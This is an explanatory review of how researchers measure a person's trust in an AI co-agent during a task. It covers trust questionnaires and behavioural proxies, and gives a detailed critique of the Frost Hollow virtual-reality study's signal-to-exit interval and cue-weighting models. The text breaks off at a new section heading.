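# Measuring a person's trust in an AI partner during a session: behavioural proxies, their limits and secondary-task designs

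## What is trust in an AI partner, and why not simply ask about it?

Trust in automation is a field of research within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It grew out of a concern that people depend on machines too much in some cases and too little in others. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field its classic definition of trust, cites examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost some of their benefit. The machines now include co-agents, AI systems that work on a task alongside a person and inform or act for them. Some co-agents keep learning during use, so the trust they deserve can change within minutes. Researchers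 would like to track the person's trust over the same minutes without interrupting the work to ask about it.

A small virtual reality experiment illustrates what a measure of trust could track. In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) built a scene called the Frost Hollow. A person in a headset stands on a warm spot while a heat gauge fills, and can turn a full gauge into a point. Roughly every twenty seconds a wind blows, and anyone still standing in its way loses the heat. The person can count the seconds or wait for the co-agent, a program that learns the rhythm of the wind and vibrates a hand controller when it predicts the next gust. The vibration is a cue, meaning a signal that an event is coming or that the person should act.

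The study's one participant, a member of the research team, wrote that they could let their mind wander once they trusted the co-agent. At other times, when the vibration cue came too late to be useful, they kept their own count and treated the vibration as a "checksum" on it. An onlooker would have had trouble telling the two apart, because in both cases the person stands still for a while and then steps aside. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the co-agent's work or advice determine what one does, while trust is an attitude that nobody can see.

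### An attitude, with something to lose

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Some psychologists had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to put oneself at risk, and others as the risky behaviour itself. To distinguish these definitions, Lee and See used a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein and placed trust at the attitude stage. In this sequence, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

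In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload also changes what people do, as does self-confidence, which here means a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the machine. Anyone who defines trust as the behaviour counts the effects of all these factors as trust. Most attempts to infer trust from behaviour run into difficulty because they can't easily separate trust from these other influences.

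Uncertainty and vulnerability belong in the definition of trust because without them a person has no need to trust. If the wind came exactly every twenty seconds and the person had a clock, they would know when to move. If the wind did them no harm, waiting for the vibration would show only that waiting is easy. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021), a review of the available measures, states that without uncertainty or risk, certainty and control replace trust. The Frost Hollow has some uncertainty, because the gap between gusts varied in two of its three conditions. It also has some risk, because a hit of more than 200 milliseconds drains a gauge that takes almost 27 seconds to fill, although only points in a game are at stake.

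Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that the experiments did not fully include the elements of trust, namely vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude. Some of the studies may therefore have measured something other than trust. Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, similarly propose that a machine's errors can affect a person's behaviour through trust only if the person has a noticeable choice and takes some risk by depending on the machine.

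A measure of trust doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Assessing calibration therefore requires measuring capability as well as trust, and high trust is desirable only if the co-agent is capable.

### Acting on a cue and resting on silence

A person working with a co-agent that gives cues can depend on the cues and also on their absence. Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, first suggested this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. He developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the cue comes. "Reliance", in Meyer's narrow sense, is holding back from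 action because no cue has come, and "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it. In the Frost Hollow, a person shows compliance by stepping aside when the controller vibrates, and reliance on silence by staying on the warm spot with a wandering mind because it has not vibrated.

Compliance should depend on how often the co-agent's cues are right (the positive predictive value), and reliance on its silence should depend on how often silence is right (the negative predictive value). These values can differ widely. Suppose that a hazard occurs in 100 of 1,000 intervals, and that the co-agent gives a cue in 90% of the intervals with a hazard and in 10% of those without. It then gives 90 correct cues and 90 false ones, so a cue is right half the time. Of the 820 silent intervals, 810 are safe, so silence is right about 99% of the time. A sensible person would be cautious about the cues but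 rely almost completely on the silence. They would have to combine these two judgements if asked to rate their trust in the co-agent with a single number.

People don't separate the responses as much as this arithmetic implies they should. In several experiments, false alarms, which should affect only compliance, also made people less willing to rely on the absence of an alarm.

Studies define "reliance" and "compliance" differently. Kohn and colleagues describe reliance as "a passive form of compliance", which makes one of Meyer's terms a subtype of the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, uses "reliance" to mean adopting the advice. When the advice is to act, Meyer would call that compliance. A report that reliance rose may therefore mean that people took more recommendations, or that they intervened less while no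 alarm was sounding.

### The questionnaires

The obvious way to measure an attitude such as trust is to ask about it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) sets a minimum of two questions, one on whether the person trusts the machine's outputs and one on whether they would follow its advice. Kohn and colleagues found sixteen kinds of self-report measure in use. The most common was a custom scale, often a single item, with no source or validation.

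The most used published questionnaire is the checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, also known as the Trust in Automation Scale. Jian's team collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, grouped them statistically, and turned the groups into twelve statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". People now rate each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve, which assumes that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension.

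Chancey's team started from theory instead. For their 2017 study, they adapted an older questionnaire on trust in computers to fit the three grounds for trust that Lee and See had proposed: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

Both are long for use during a task. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) cut the Jian checklist to three statements, called the S-TIAS, about the person's confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether they can trust it. They chose the statements using answers from 540 people in two studies, then tested the short form on 362 more. It distinguished trustworthy from untrustworthy systems, and it predicted people's intention to use the system about as well as the full scale did.

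That is a decent result, but the participants only read short descriptions of an AI system and never worked with one. Each person saw one description and gave one set of ratings, so the studies show that the scale can distinguish two groups of readers, but not that it can detect a change in one person between the third minute and the fifth. The outcome was also a stated intention, and McGrath and colleagues themselves ask for tests against actual behaviour. A smaller problem is that "The AI assistant is reliable" expresses a belief about the system, which comes before trust in Lee and See's chain. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) accordingly describes the checklist and its short form as measures of a judgment about trustworthiness.

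A more serious problem appears when the same people fill in two of these questionnaires. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) pooled the answers of 129 students from four flight-simulator experiments, in which the students rated a usually correct alarm system on both the Jian and the Chancey scales. Factor analysis looks for the few underlying quantities that would explain why answers to some items rise and fall together. Multilevel analysis does this separately for differences between people and for changes within one person from trial to trial.

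The two scales were only weakly related. Much of the gap came from Jian's distrust items, which predicted none of Chancey's three factors, while Jian's trust items predicted all three with small to medium effects. Trust and distrust also formed separate factors, and Yamani and colleagues conclude that the usual averaged score may not be appropriate. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but are less concerned about averaging. They note that the second factor could be an artefact of the reverse-worded items, and they take the high consistency among all twelve items as a sign that the average is sound. High consistency is weak evidence for this, because two correlated factors can produce it just as one can.

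The choice of scale also changes the findings of individual experiments. In one of the four experiments, people who did three tasks at once reported more trust than people who did two on the Jian scale, but the Chancey scale showed no difference. In another, a heavier task load affected trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. All four experiments came from one laboratory and used one kind of alarm, and Chancey co-authored the analysis, so a replication elsewhere would be useful. Until there is one, researchers who validate a behavioural measure against "trust" need to say which questionnaire they used, because the other might have led to a different conclusion.

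### What it costs to keep asking

Even a perfect questionnaire would be hard to use during a trial. A five-minute trial in the Frost Hollow has about fifteen gusts, so asking just the three S-TIAS questions after each one would require 45 answers from someone who has a controller in each hand and around sixteen seconds of calm at a time. Kohn and colleagues note that stopping a task for a questionnaire can change the nature of the task and worsen performance. Researchers therefore tend to give the longer scales at the end of a block of trials, so the answers depend on memory.

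The Frost Hollow notes, which the participant wrote after each session of nine trials, show what this gains and loses. They contain the most informative evidence in the study, including the remark about the checksum, which no recording of movements would have revealed. But we cannot use them to trace a change of mind to a precise moment, such as the fourth gust of the second trial.

Asking could also alter the trust itself. A person who has just rated a co-agent may start watching it for mistakes. McGrath and colleagues raise the possibility that a twelve-item scale influences the interaction, and it is a reasonable worry, though the direct evidence so far is mild. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared people who had to report their trust during a question-answering task with people who did not:

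| | Asked about trust | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 61.9% | 60.2% |
| Switch rate | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) | 34.8% | 37.2% |

The differences are small, but the comparison covers what people decided and doesn't show whether their trust changed. A series of separate questions also has natural pauses for a rating, while keeping time has none. Someone who is counting seconds and has to stop and rate their confidence will probably lose count, and may then wait for the cue because they have no alternative.

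### Three tests for a proxy

Researchers are therefore interested in proxy measures, which are things they can observe and record in place of trust. Candidates include how soon a person moves after a cue, whether they accept advice, how often they check on the co-agent, and what else they do while it handles the task. A candidate has to pass three tests.

A behavioural proxy for trust should change when trust changes. Researchers usually test this by varying something that ought to affect trust, such as how often the co-agent is right, and checking whether both the proxy and the trust ratings respond. Because trust questionnaires agree only loosely with each other, a match with one of them is weak evidence that the proxy measures trust. The evidence is stronger if the proxy responds to the change in the co-agent and also agrees with more than one questionnaire.

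The harder requirement is that a behavioural proxy for trust should not change when only something else does. Kohn and colleagues warn that people may go along with a machine because they are busy, and that they rely on themselves when the risk is high, whatever they think of the machine. A fair check holds the co-agent constant and varies the workload, the stakes or the lead time, which is the time between the cue and the event it announces. Even this check may not isolate the cause, because extra work may change the attitude along with the behaviour. In one of the experiments that Yamani and colleagues pooled, trust ratings on both scales fell when a manual tracking task became harder.

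A measure of trust should also register change at the time scale of interest. Brenneis and colleagues wanted measures that could show trust changing over a trial or across sessions. Their co-agent started every trial with nothing learned and could become useful within a few gusts, so one score per trial would average the person's doubt in the first minute with their confidence in the last. One score per trial is enough to track a change that takes a month of sessions.

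## What did the Frost Hollow study learn from the timing of a person's moves?

The Frost Hollow experiment yielded a measure that can change with every gust of wind. The software logged when the co-agent vibrated the controller and when the person stepped off the warm spot. The time from the vibration to the step is the signal-to-exit interval, which is positive if the person left after the vibration and negative if they left before it. The research team advised against concluding that a person who waits for the vibration trusts the co-agent and that a person who leaves before it doesn't.

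The team described the experiment in three papers. Brenneis and colleagues concentrate on the person's behaviour. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) gives the longest account, with the most detail on the design and the participant's notes. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022) presents the human trials alongside simulations in which a second program plays the game.

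### A game of leaving at the right moment

The warm spot is a circle with a radius of 16.5 centimetres, and the wind reaches everything within a metre of its centre. Each gust lasts four seconds. The calm between gusts never lasts more than 22 seconds, which is too short to fill the gauge, so nobody can earn a point without dodging at least one gust and coming back. People lose time on the warm spot if they leave too early and lose the heat already in the gauge if they leave too late.

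Pilarski and colleagues made it hard for the participant to keep time. He had no clock, though he could count in his head. The gauge became visible only when it was at least nine-tenths full. A recording of wind rose and fell every seven seconds, out of step with the real gusts, and birdsong started at random times.

The gusts followed one of three patterns. In the fixed condition, every calm within a trial had the same length, but that length varied between trials from about 12 to 20 seconds, so a count that worked in one trial was of little use in the next. In the drifting condition, each calm was up to two seconds longer or shorter than the previous one. In the random condition, the software picked a new length between 12 and 22 seconds for each calm.

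The participant was a 40-year-old man from the research team, which could not recruit outsiders during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over a month he completed ten sessions of nine five-minute trials. In each session he faced each of the three wind patterns once alone and once with each of two co-agents, which gave ten trials for every combination. He knew how both co-agents worked but never saw the order of the trials, and two colleagues analysed his movements and his notes separately. His instructions were to walk off the spot in three measured steps, without running.

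In the simulations, which used a simplified version of the game, programs that learned by trial and error earned no points unless a co-agent gave them cues. The participant, however, earned about as many points alone, by counting, as he did with a co-agent. He could therefore choose whether to use the cue, which is one of the conditions that Chancey's team set for trust to affect behaviour.

### How the co-agent learns when to vibrate

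The co-agent receives one piece of information about the world. At each time step of about 8 milliseconds, it registers whether the wind is blowing. From this it learns a general value function, a running estimate of how much of some signal lies ahead, in which near moments count for more than distant ones. Here the signal C is 1 while the wind blows and 0 during a calm. Each further step into the future counts for 0.99 times as much as the step before, so the prediction V at time t is an estimate of the expected value of

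C(t+1) + 0.99 C(t+2) + 0.99² C(t+3) + …

This sum is practically zero ten seconds before a gust, climbs steeply over the last few seconds and reaches about 99 as the gust begins. The co-agent vibrates the right-hand controller whenever V is above 10. The left-hand controller vibrates during the gust itself. A perfect prediction would pass 10 about 228 steps before the gust and give the person around 1.8 seconds of warning.

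To learn this prediction afresh in each trial, the co-agent uses temporal-difference learning, a method that corrects each prediction in the light of the next one. The error at each step is

δ = C(t+1) + 0.99 V(t+1) − V(t)

Suppose the co-agent predicts no wind and a gust arrives. C jumps to 1, the error is positive, and the co-agent raises its prediction for the moments just before the gust. When those moments come round again, their prediction is already high, so the moments before them produce a positive error and the co-agent raises its prediction for those too. The high predictions spread backwards from the gust in this way until V passes 10 early enough to give a useful warning. This can take several gusts, because the learning settings let each error correct mainly the last half-second or so of predictions.

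Its speed depends on how the co-agent divides up time. Both co-agents restart a stopwatch when a gust ends and split the time that follows into 40 slots, each with its own adjustable weight. The bit cascade's slots all last half a second, while the tile-coded trace's slots get longer as the calm goes on. With the team's published settings, the trace's first slot lasts about a tenth of a second and its 39th almost three seconds. The 40th begins 14.7 seconds after a gust ends and runs until the next one is over.

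If the calm lasts 16 seconds, the 40th slot of the tile-coded trace covers the last second or so of calm and the entire gust. A single gust gives the co-agent hundreds of chances to correct that one weight, so it can vibrate the next time the trace reaches that slot. The bit cascade spreads the same gust over eight slots, and the prediction then has to pass back through several more. Its predictions take longer to learn but end up more accurate, because its slots are finer near the gust. It also predicts poorly when a gust comes later than any before it, because it reaches slots whose weights are still at zero. We can therefore call the tile-coded trace the fast learner and the bit cascade the slow learner.

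With fixed gaps, the fast learner gave reliably useful cues after the second gust, and the slow learner after the sixth or seventh, roughly two minutes into a five-minute trial. Both took longer in the drifting and random conditions, but the fast learner was still quicker.

### How much warning is enough?

A cue is useful only if it leaves the participant enough time to walk out of the wind's reach. Brenneis and colleagues put the minimum at 0.89 seconds, based on his average speed and not counting his reaction time. But Pilarski and colleagues give the same number for his average speed, 0.89 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

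These two figures don't fit the dimensions of the game. At 0.89 metres per second, walking the metre from the centre to safety takes 1.12 seconds. Even from the nearest edge of the warm spot, 83.5 centimetres from safety, it takes 0.94 seconds. Somebody who covered the metre in 0.89 seconds would be walking at 1.12 metres per second. One of the two numbers may therefore have the wrong unit, but the papers don't show which.

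The error, if it is one, does little harm to the comparison between the co-agents, because the fast learner's cues came earlier in all three conditions. But it makes the count of useful cues look too high. With a minimum of 1.12 seconds, plus the time it takes to notice a vibration and start walking, some cues the papers count as useful would have come too late. The signal-to-exit interval doesn't depend on this minimum.

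### Points, hits and heat

The score, the most obvious measure of the co-agents' effect, did not differ significantly under any wind pattern. However, the time the participant spent in the wind did differ, as did the heat he collected, which reflects his time on the warm spot.

| Gaps between gusts | Points | Time in the wind | Heat collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No significant difference | Less with either co-agent than with none | No significant difference |
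| Drifting | No significant difference | No significant difference | Less with the fast learner than with the slow learner |
| Random | No significant difference | Less with the fast learner than with the slow learner or none | Less with the fast learner than with the slow learner or none |

Brenneis and colleagues read the pattern as the man being more cautious with the fast-learning co-agent, since he gave up some heat and avoided some hits. But the pattern may have come more from the timing of the co-agent's cues than from his own caution. A person who simply obeys a cue that comes earlier than necessary will spend less time on the warm spot and in the wind, without having decided to be careful.

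The evidence for these differences is also weak. Each comparison uses ten pairs of trials, and several results were barely significant. For example, the finding that the slow learner reduced hits in the fixed condition, which is important to the argument about trust, had a corrected p-value of 0.043.

### What the interval is made of

The signal-to-exit interval showed a much larger difference. With the fast learner, the participant nearly always left after the cue, and in the fixed condition he did so from as early as the second or third gust. With the slow learner, he was much more likely to leave before the cue, and when the gaps were fixed he relied entirely on his own timing. In the drifting and random conditions, he eventually left after the cue with both co-agents, though he matched his exits to the fast learner's cues more readily.

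This looks like a record of trust growing quickly in one co-agent and slowly or not at all in the other. The trouble is that the interval mixes two quantities, only one of which belongs to the person. One is the lead time, from the cue to the gust. The other is the safety margin that the person keeps, from their exit to the gust. The relation between them is simple:

signal-to-exit interval = lead time − safety margin

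Someone who ignores the co-agent completely and always leaves three seconds before the wind behaves the same way whenever the cue comes, but the interval from the cue to their departure changes. If the cue comes five seconds before the wind, the interval is 5 − 3 = +2 seconds, and the person seems to have waited for the cue. If it comes half a second before the wind, the interval is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 seconds, and the person seems to have disregarded it.

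A co-agent that learns during the trial makes this worse. If its lead time grew from half a second to five seconds over the first few gusts, the interval would grow by 4.5 seconds even if the person's timing stayed the same, and this would look just like growing trust. The designer's choice of threshold has a similar effect. Lowering it from 10 to 5 would move a perfect prediction's cue from about 1.8 to about 2.4 seconds before the gust. For a person who always leaves two seconds before the gust, this would change the interval from slightly negative to positive.

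Late cues also make the interval negative. A person who waits for a cue that comes half a second before the wind can't get clear in time, so anybody who cares about their heat will leave before the cue. Late cues are a good reason not to trust a co-agent, so a negative interval and low trust will often go together. But the interval then reflects the co-agent's competence, which the researchers can read directly from its log, and adds no information about whether the person has noticed.

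Pilarski and colleagues also measured when the participant left the warm spot relative to the gust, without reference to the cue. These exit times differed between the two co-agents only in the drifting condition, and the team judged even the significant differences too small to matter in practice. The signal-to-exit interval, however, differed sharply between the co-agents under every wind pattern. If the participant left at about the same point before the gust with either co-agent, most of the difference in the interval must come from when the cues arrived.

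That doesn't prove he ignored the cues. He may have waited for the fast learner's vibration, which happened to come at about the time he would have left anyway. Checking whether his exit times shifted with the cues from gust to gust could separate the two possibilities.

One comparison seems to favour the trust reading. The team had chosen the settings so that both co-agents would give roughly equal notice once their predictions had settled. In the fixed condition, the slow learner's cues were useful from about the seventh gust, yet the participant kept leaving before them. A person who had lost trust in the co-agent early and never regained it would behave this way, which fits the suggestion by Brenneis and colleagues that early experience strongly influences trust. However, they also note that the fast learner reliably gave more lead time than necessary and the slow learner did not. The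 participant may therefore have left early out of caution, because the slow learner's cues allowed enough time to escape but less than the participant wanted.

Butcher and colleagues follow one difficult trial, with random gaps and the slow learner, in which both quantities change at once. The participant left on his own count until the fourth gust, when the first useful cue came. The cues then failed on five of the next six gusts, and he lost his heat to the wind several times. By the eleventh gust he was again leaving well ahead of the cue and wasting much of the calm. This return to early exits is a change in his own behaviour, which the safety margin records whatever the co-agent does. The change could reflect lost trust, or ordinary caution after those losses.

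### Waiting without trust, and trust without waiting

The participant's notes were the team's main reason to doubt that the sign of the interval indicates trust. He treated the cue as a source of information about time and used it in his own plans. In some trials with short gaps, he used it as the "checksum" on his count. He also used the cues to work out which wind pattern he was facing, and he watched whether the delay between cue and gust was growing or shrinking. He could do all of this and still leave before the cue. People correct their count by a cue only if they believe it carries information, so a negative interval can occur with a fair amount of trust.

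In the fixed condition, the participant didn't wait for the slow learner's cues, yet the wind hit him less than when he had no co-agent. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that he was using the vibration as a checksum for his own count. This is plausible, but his notes don't tie the checksum remark to a particular co-agent, so the team inferred the link to the slow learner.

Another, simpler explanation may be that he used the co-agent as a backup for when he lost count. The left-hand controller vibrated with every gust, so he could check his count even when he was alone. The co-agent added a prompt before or near the start of the wind. If he lost count and was still on the warm spot, a late prompt would get him moving a little sooner and so reduce his hits, which are measured by time spent in the wind. He would need the prompt only occasionally, so the average interval would remain negative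 even though he depended on the co-agent for those gusts.

On other occasions he deliberately stayed put after the cue. When the gauge was almost full, he sometimes gambled that he could finish filling it and cash in the point before the wind came, which he called "racing the pulse". Racing makes the interval longer, so a researcher who took a prompt response as the sign of trust would score it as hesitation, even though continuing to fill the gauge after the warning takes a good deal of confidence in the co-agent's timing.

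The logs contain 14 cases in which the participant cashed in a point between a cue and a gust, and 13 of them came from trials with the fast learner. Brenneis and colleagues consider this a possible sign of intense trust, but note that the fast learner's cues came early enough to allow it, while the slow learner's seldom did. A fair comparison would divide the number of these cases by the number of opportunities, meaning gusts for which the gauge was nearly full at the cue and enough time remained to cash in. The papers don't report the number of opportunities, and 14 cases in 60 trials with a co-agent would be a small sample for estimating a rate anyway.

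Racing also seems inconsistent with the supposed caution. Brenneis and colleagues reconcile the two by proposing that high trust lets a person choose freely between bold and careful play. That may be right, but if high trust can lead to either, it is hard to infer trust from either one.

The notes also describe the opposite problem, in which the participant followed cues without much trust. He found counting tiring and dull, and began his notes on the second session with "Another 8 sessions of this? Sigh." He thought that he was "too eager" to hand the timing over and that he stopped counting sooner than was wise. In some runs he panicked slightly when he realised partway through a calm that he had forgotten to start counting, but he then moved safely when the cue came. The log would still show a positive interval for such a gust. Pilarski and colleagues take the panic as a sign that he didn't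 yet fully trust the co-agent. They leave open whether trust leads people to offload mental work or the wish to offload it leads them to trust too soon.

These remarks were partly prompted. One of the questions that guided the notes was whether he had figured out the co-agent "or just start to trust it", and he added his own questions about when trust and confidence came and went, so it is not very surprising that trust emerged as a main theme. His descriptions of how he used the cues are better evidence than the prominence of the word "trust", because none of the questions suggested checksums or races.

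### What one expert can show

Psychology has some distinguished examples of studies whose only participant helped to design them. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend experiments that make many observations of few people. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and Gustav Fechner did most of his work on sensation in the same way. Ninety trials with one man can show differences in his behaviour that would be hidden by differences between people if ninety people did one trial each.

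The defence is conditional, because Smith and Little credit the success of such work to precise measurement, strong theory and tight experimental control. They also criticise instruments whose relation to what they are meant to measure is unknown. The Frost Hollow software measured seconds and metres well enough, but the relation between seconds and trust was unknown, and more trials with the same participant would not have revealed it.

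The study also has fewer independent observations than it seems. To compare the signal-to-exit intervals, Pilarski and colleagues treated every gust as independent, which gives well over a hundred observations for each combination of wind pattern and co-agent. But each combination had only ten trials, and the gusts within a trial share one learning co-agent and one person's mood and strategy. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) warns that treating related observations as independent can lead to meaningless results. The intervals probably did differ between the co-agents, since the gap was large and has a clear mechanical reason, but the tiny p-values exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

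The claim that the sign of the interval reveals trust is general, so one person who uses cues without waiting for them, or follows cues he doesn't yet trust, is enough to refute it. The arithmetic of lead time and safety margin doesn't depend on data from participants.

The study can't show how common such behaviour is. Brenneis and colleagues think the checksum is probably peculiar to people who know how these co-agents learn. A newcomer might obey every vibration or ignore them all, and would be learning the game while the co-agent was learning to predict the wind. The study also can't establish that the fast learner earned more trust, or that it did so by learning fast. Its long slots made it learn quickly and also made its cues early, and no condition separates the two effects. The participant wrote that he came to trust a co-agent quickly "when it learned fast", but as an expert he may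 have recognised which one he had from the pattern of its cues and known what to expect of it.

More participants would help, and their data need not be averaged. *When Average is Over* describes how perception researchers often test themselves first, then plot each new person's data separately and treat that person as a replication of the experiment. In the Frost Hollow, this would show whether each new participant leaves in response to the cues or merely at the same time.

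Brenneis and colleagues recommend adding a voluntary second task for people to do while gathering heat, as a more direct measure of trust. They also recommend a comparison with a co-agent that has finished learning before the trial begins. If the gaps between gusts were fixed, this co-agent would signal at the same point before every gust, so any change in the signal-to-exit interval would have to come from the person.

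## When can response timing stand in for trust?

Even if a co-agent's lead time never varies, a person may start leaving earlier or later for reasons other than a change in trust. They may have become better at counting, more tired, or less willing to risk a nearly full gauge.

Response time is a popular measure of trust. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five highly recommended behavioural indicators, including the time an operator takes to act after an alert. The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* also lists response latency as a behavioural measure.

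Researchers don't agree on whether a fast response indicates trust or the lack of it. Kohn and colleagues describe both readings in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. A person who quickly accepts a recommendation seems to trust it. But a person who reacts slowly to an event the machine was supposed to handle also seems to trust the machine, because they were unprepared to step in. Kohn and colleagues add that the evidence for the second reading is mixed.

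Fast and slow responses can both indicate trust if the fast ones reflect compliance with alerts and the slow ones reflect reliance on the system's silence. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), used both measures in the same experiments, in which student pilots watched for other aircraft on a collision course. They took a fast response after an alert as a sign of compliance, and a slow response to a conflict that the alert had missed as a sign of reliance. Averaging the two kinds of response time would partly cancel out the effect of trust.

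### The parts of a response

Suppose that a person in the Frost Hollow has learned that the cue usually comes two seconds before the wind. In a simple model, they predict when the wind will arrive by mixing what the cue implies with what their own count implies. They then subtract the time they need to walk clear and some extra time for safety:

start of movement = w × (cue time + usual lead time) + (1 − w) × own estimate − movement time − extra caution

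Only the weight w describes how much the person lets the co-agent influence their decision. It ranges from 0, where they ignore the cue, to 1, where they go entirely by it. Everything else in the equation can change the response time while w stays the same. The co-agent may give its cue later, or the person may count too fast, be standing closer to the edge of the warm spot, or have more heat to lose.

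The model applies after the cue arrives. Before then, the person has only their own count and the co-agent's silence, which is also informative if the co-agent rarely misses a gust.

### How much weight should a cue get?

Psychologists who study perception have a standard model of how people combine two imperfect sources of information, such as sight and sound. If neither source is biased and their errors are independent, the most precise combined estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error σ. For the cue, this gives

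w = (1/σ²_cue) / (1/σ²_cue + 1/σ²_own)

Suppose two people both judge, correctly, that the cue predicts the wind with a typical error of one second. One is a poor counter, with a typical error of three seconds, and the other is a good counter, with a typical error of one second. The cue comes 14 seconds into the calm, which implies wind at 16 seconds, but each person's own count points to 19 seconds. Both allow one second for walking and one for safety.

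| | Poor counter | Good counter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the cue | 1 s | 1 s |
| Typical error of own count | 3 s | 1 s |
| Weight given to the cue | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Predicted arrival of the wind | 16.3 s | 17.5 s |
| Start of movement | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Delay after the cue | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |

The two people have the same opinion of the cue and differ only in how well they can do without it. A researcher who took a fast response as a sign of trust would therefore be wrong to conclude that the poor counter trusts the co-agent much more. The weight each person gives the cue is closer to a measure of trust relative to self-confidence than of trust alone.

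A researcher who also knows how accurately each person counts without help can correct for this by turning the formula round:

σ²_cue = σ²_own × (1 − w)/w

This gives 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1 for the poor counter and 1 × 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the good counter. The result is the error that each person seems to attribute to the cue, and it is probably the closest timing can come to measuring trust. It is still a belief about the cue's accuracy, which comes before the attitude in Lee and See's sequence. The calculation also assumes that people know how well they count. An overconfident counter would give the cue too little weight and appear to distrust it.

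Some evidence suggests that people combine information about time in this way. Hartcher-O'Brien, Di Luca and Ernst (2014), in *The Duration of Uncertain Times*, asked eight people to compare intervals of about half a second that they could both hear and see. On some trials, the sound and the light differed in length by 50 milliseconds, so the judged length showed which one the person had followed. The researchers also added background noise to make the sound harder to hear. With the sound alone, people needed a 19% difference in length to tell two intervals apart in the lowest noise and a 54% difference in the highest. With the light alone, they needed 29%. From these averages, the formula gives the sound a weight of about 0.70 in the lowest noise and 0.22 in the highest. People shifted towards the light as the noise grew, and their weights agreed well with the predictions.

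In *Duration estimates within a modality are integrated sub-optimally*, Cai and Eagleman (2015) showed people two moving patterns that appeared and disappeared together. A fast-moving pattern seems to last longer than a slow one, so the two gave conflicting impressions of the same interval. People averaged these impressions, but their weights differed from the optimal ones. Both experiments also used intervals of about a second or less, whereas a calm in the Frost Hollow lasts 12 seconds or more. The formula is useful for seeing what a response time contains, but nobody has shown that people follow it when they combine a count with a co-agent's cue.

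People also have to learn how much weight a cue deserves. In four experiments reported in *Using the past to estimate sensory uncertainty*, people judged where a sound came from while they saw lights whose reliability changed over time. The weight they gave the lights depended on earlier signals as well as the current one. If people treat a co-agent similarly, the weight they give its cues will lag behind its accuracy, and they will keep discounting those cues for a while after it has learned to predict the wind.

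A cue can also influence people who have good reason to ignore it. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants only partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were and kept responding to warnings that carried no valid information. Warnings integrated with the display they were judging were particularly hard to ignore. A vibration in the hand may be similarly hard to ignore, so a weight above zero doesn't prove that the person trusts the co-agent.

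### The price of being early or late

The person's extra caution depends on the penalty for a mistake. Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, rewarded people for finishing a movement within a set time window, and penalised slower movements in some conditions and faster ones in others. People shifted their timing to suit the penalties and earned nearly as much as they could, given the natural variability in their timing. According to *Individual optimization of risky decisions in duration and distance estimations*, someone who is penalised for acting too soon should aim later than the ideal moment, and the less precise their timing is, the later they should aim.

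In the Frost Hollow, a person with a lot of heat to lose has the opposite reason to aim early. Suppose that the two counters always allow a safety margin of twice their typical error. Alone, the poor counter would leave six seconds before the predicted wind and the good counter two seconds before it. Combining the count with the cue reduces their typical errors to 0.95 and 0.71 seconds, so they can stay until 1.9 and 1.4 seconds before the wind. The co-agent therefore gives the poor counter about four more seconds on the warm spot and the good counter about half a second, even though both think equally well of the cue.

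Researchers have to measure each person's caution, rather than calculate it from the scoring rules, before attributing the rest of the timing to trust. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015), in *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal when the gain function is asymmetric*, found that people no longer chose the best timing when the gains and losses on the two sides of the ideal moment were unequal. The losses from leaving early and leaving late are also unequal in the Frost Hollow.

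### Alarms that are sometimes false

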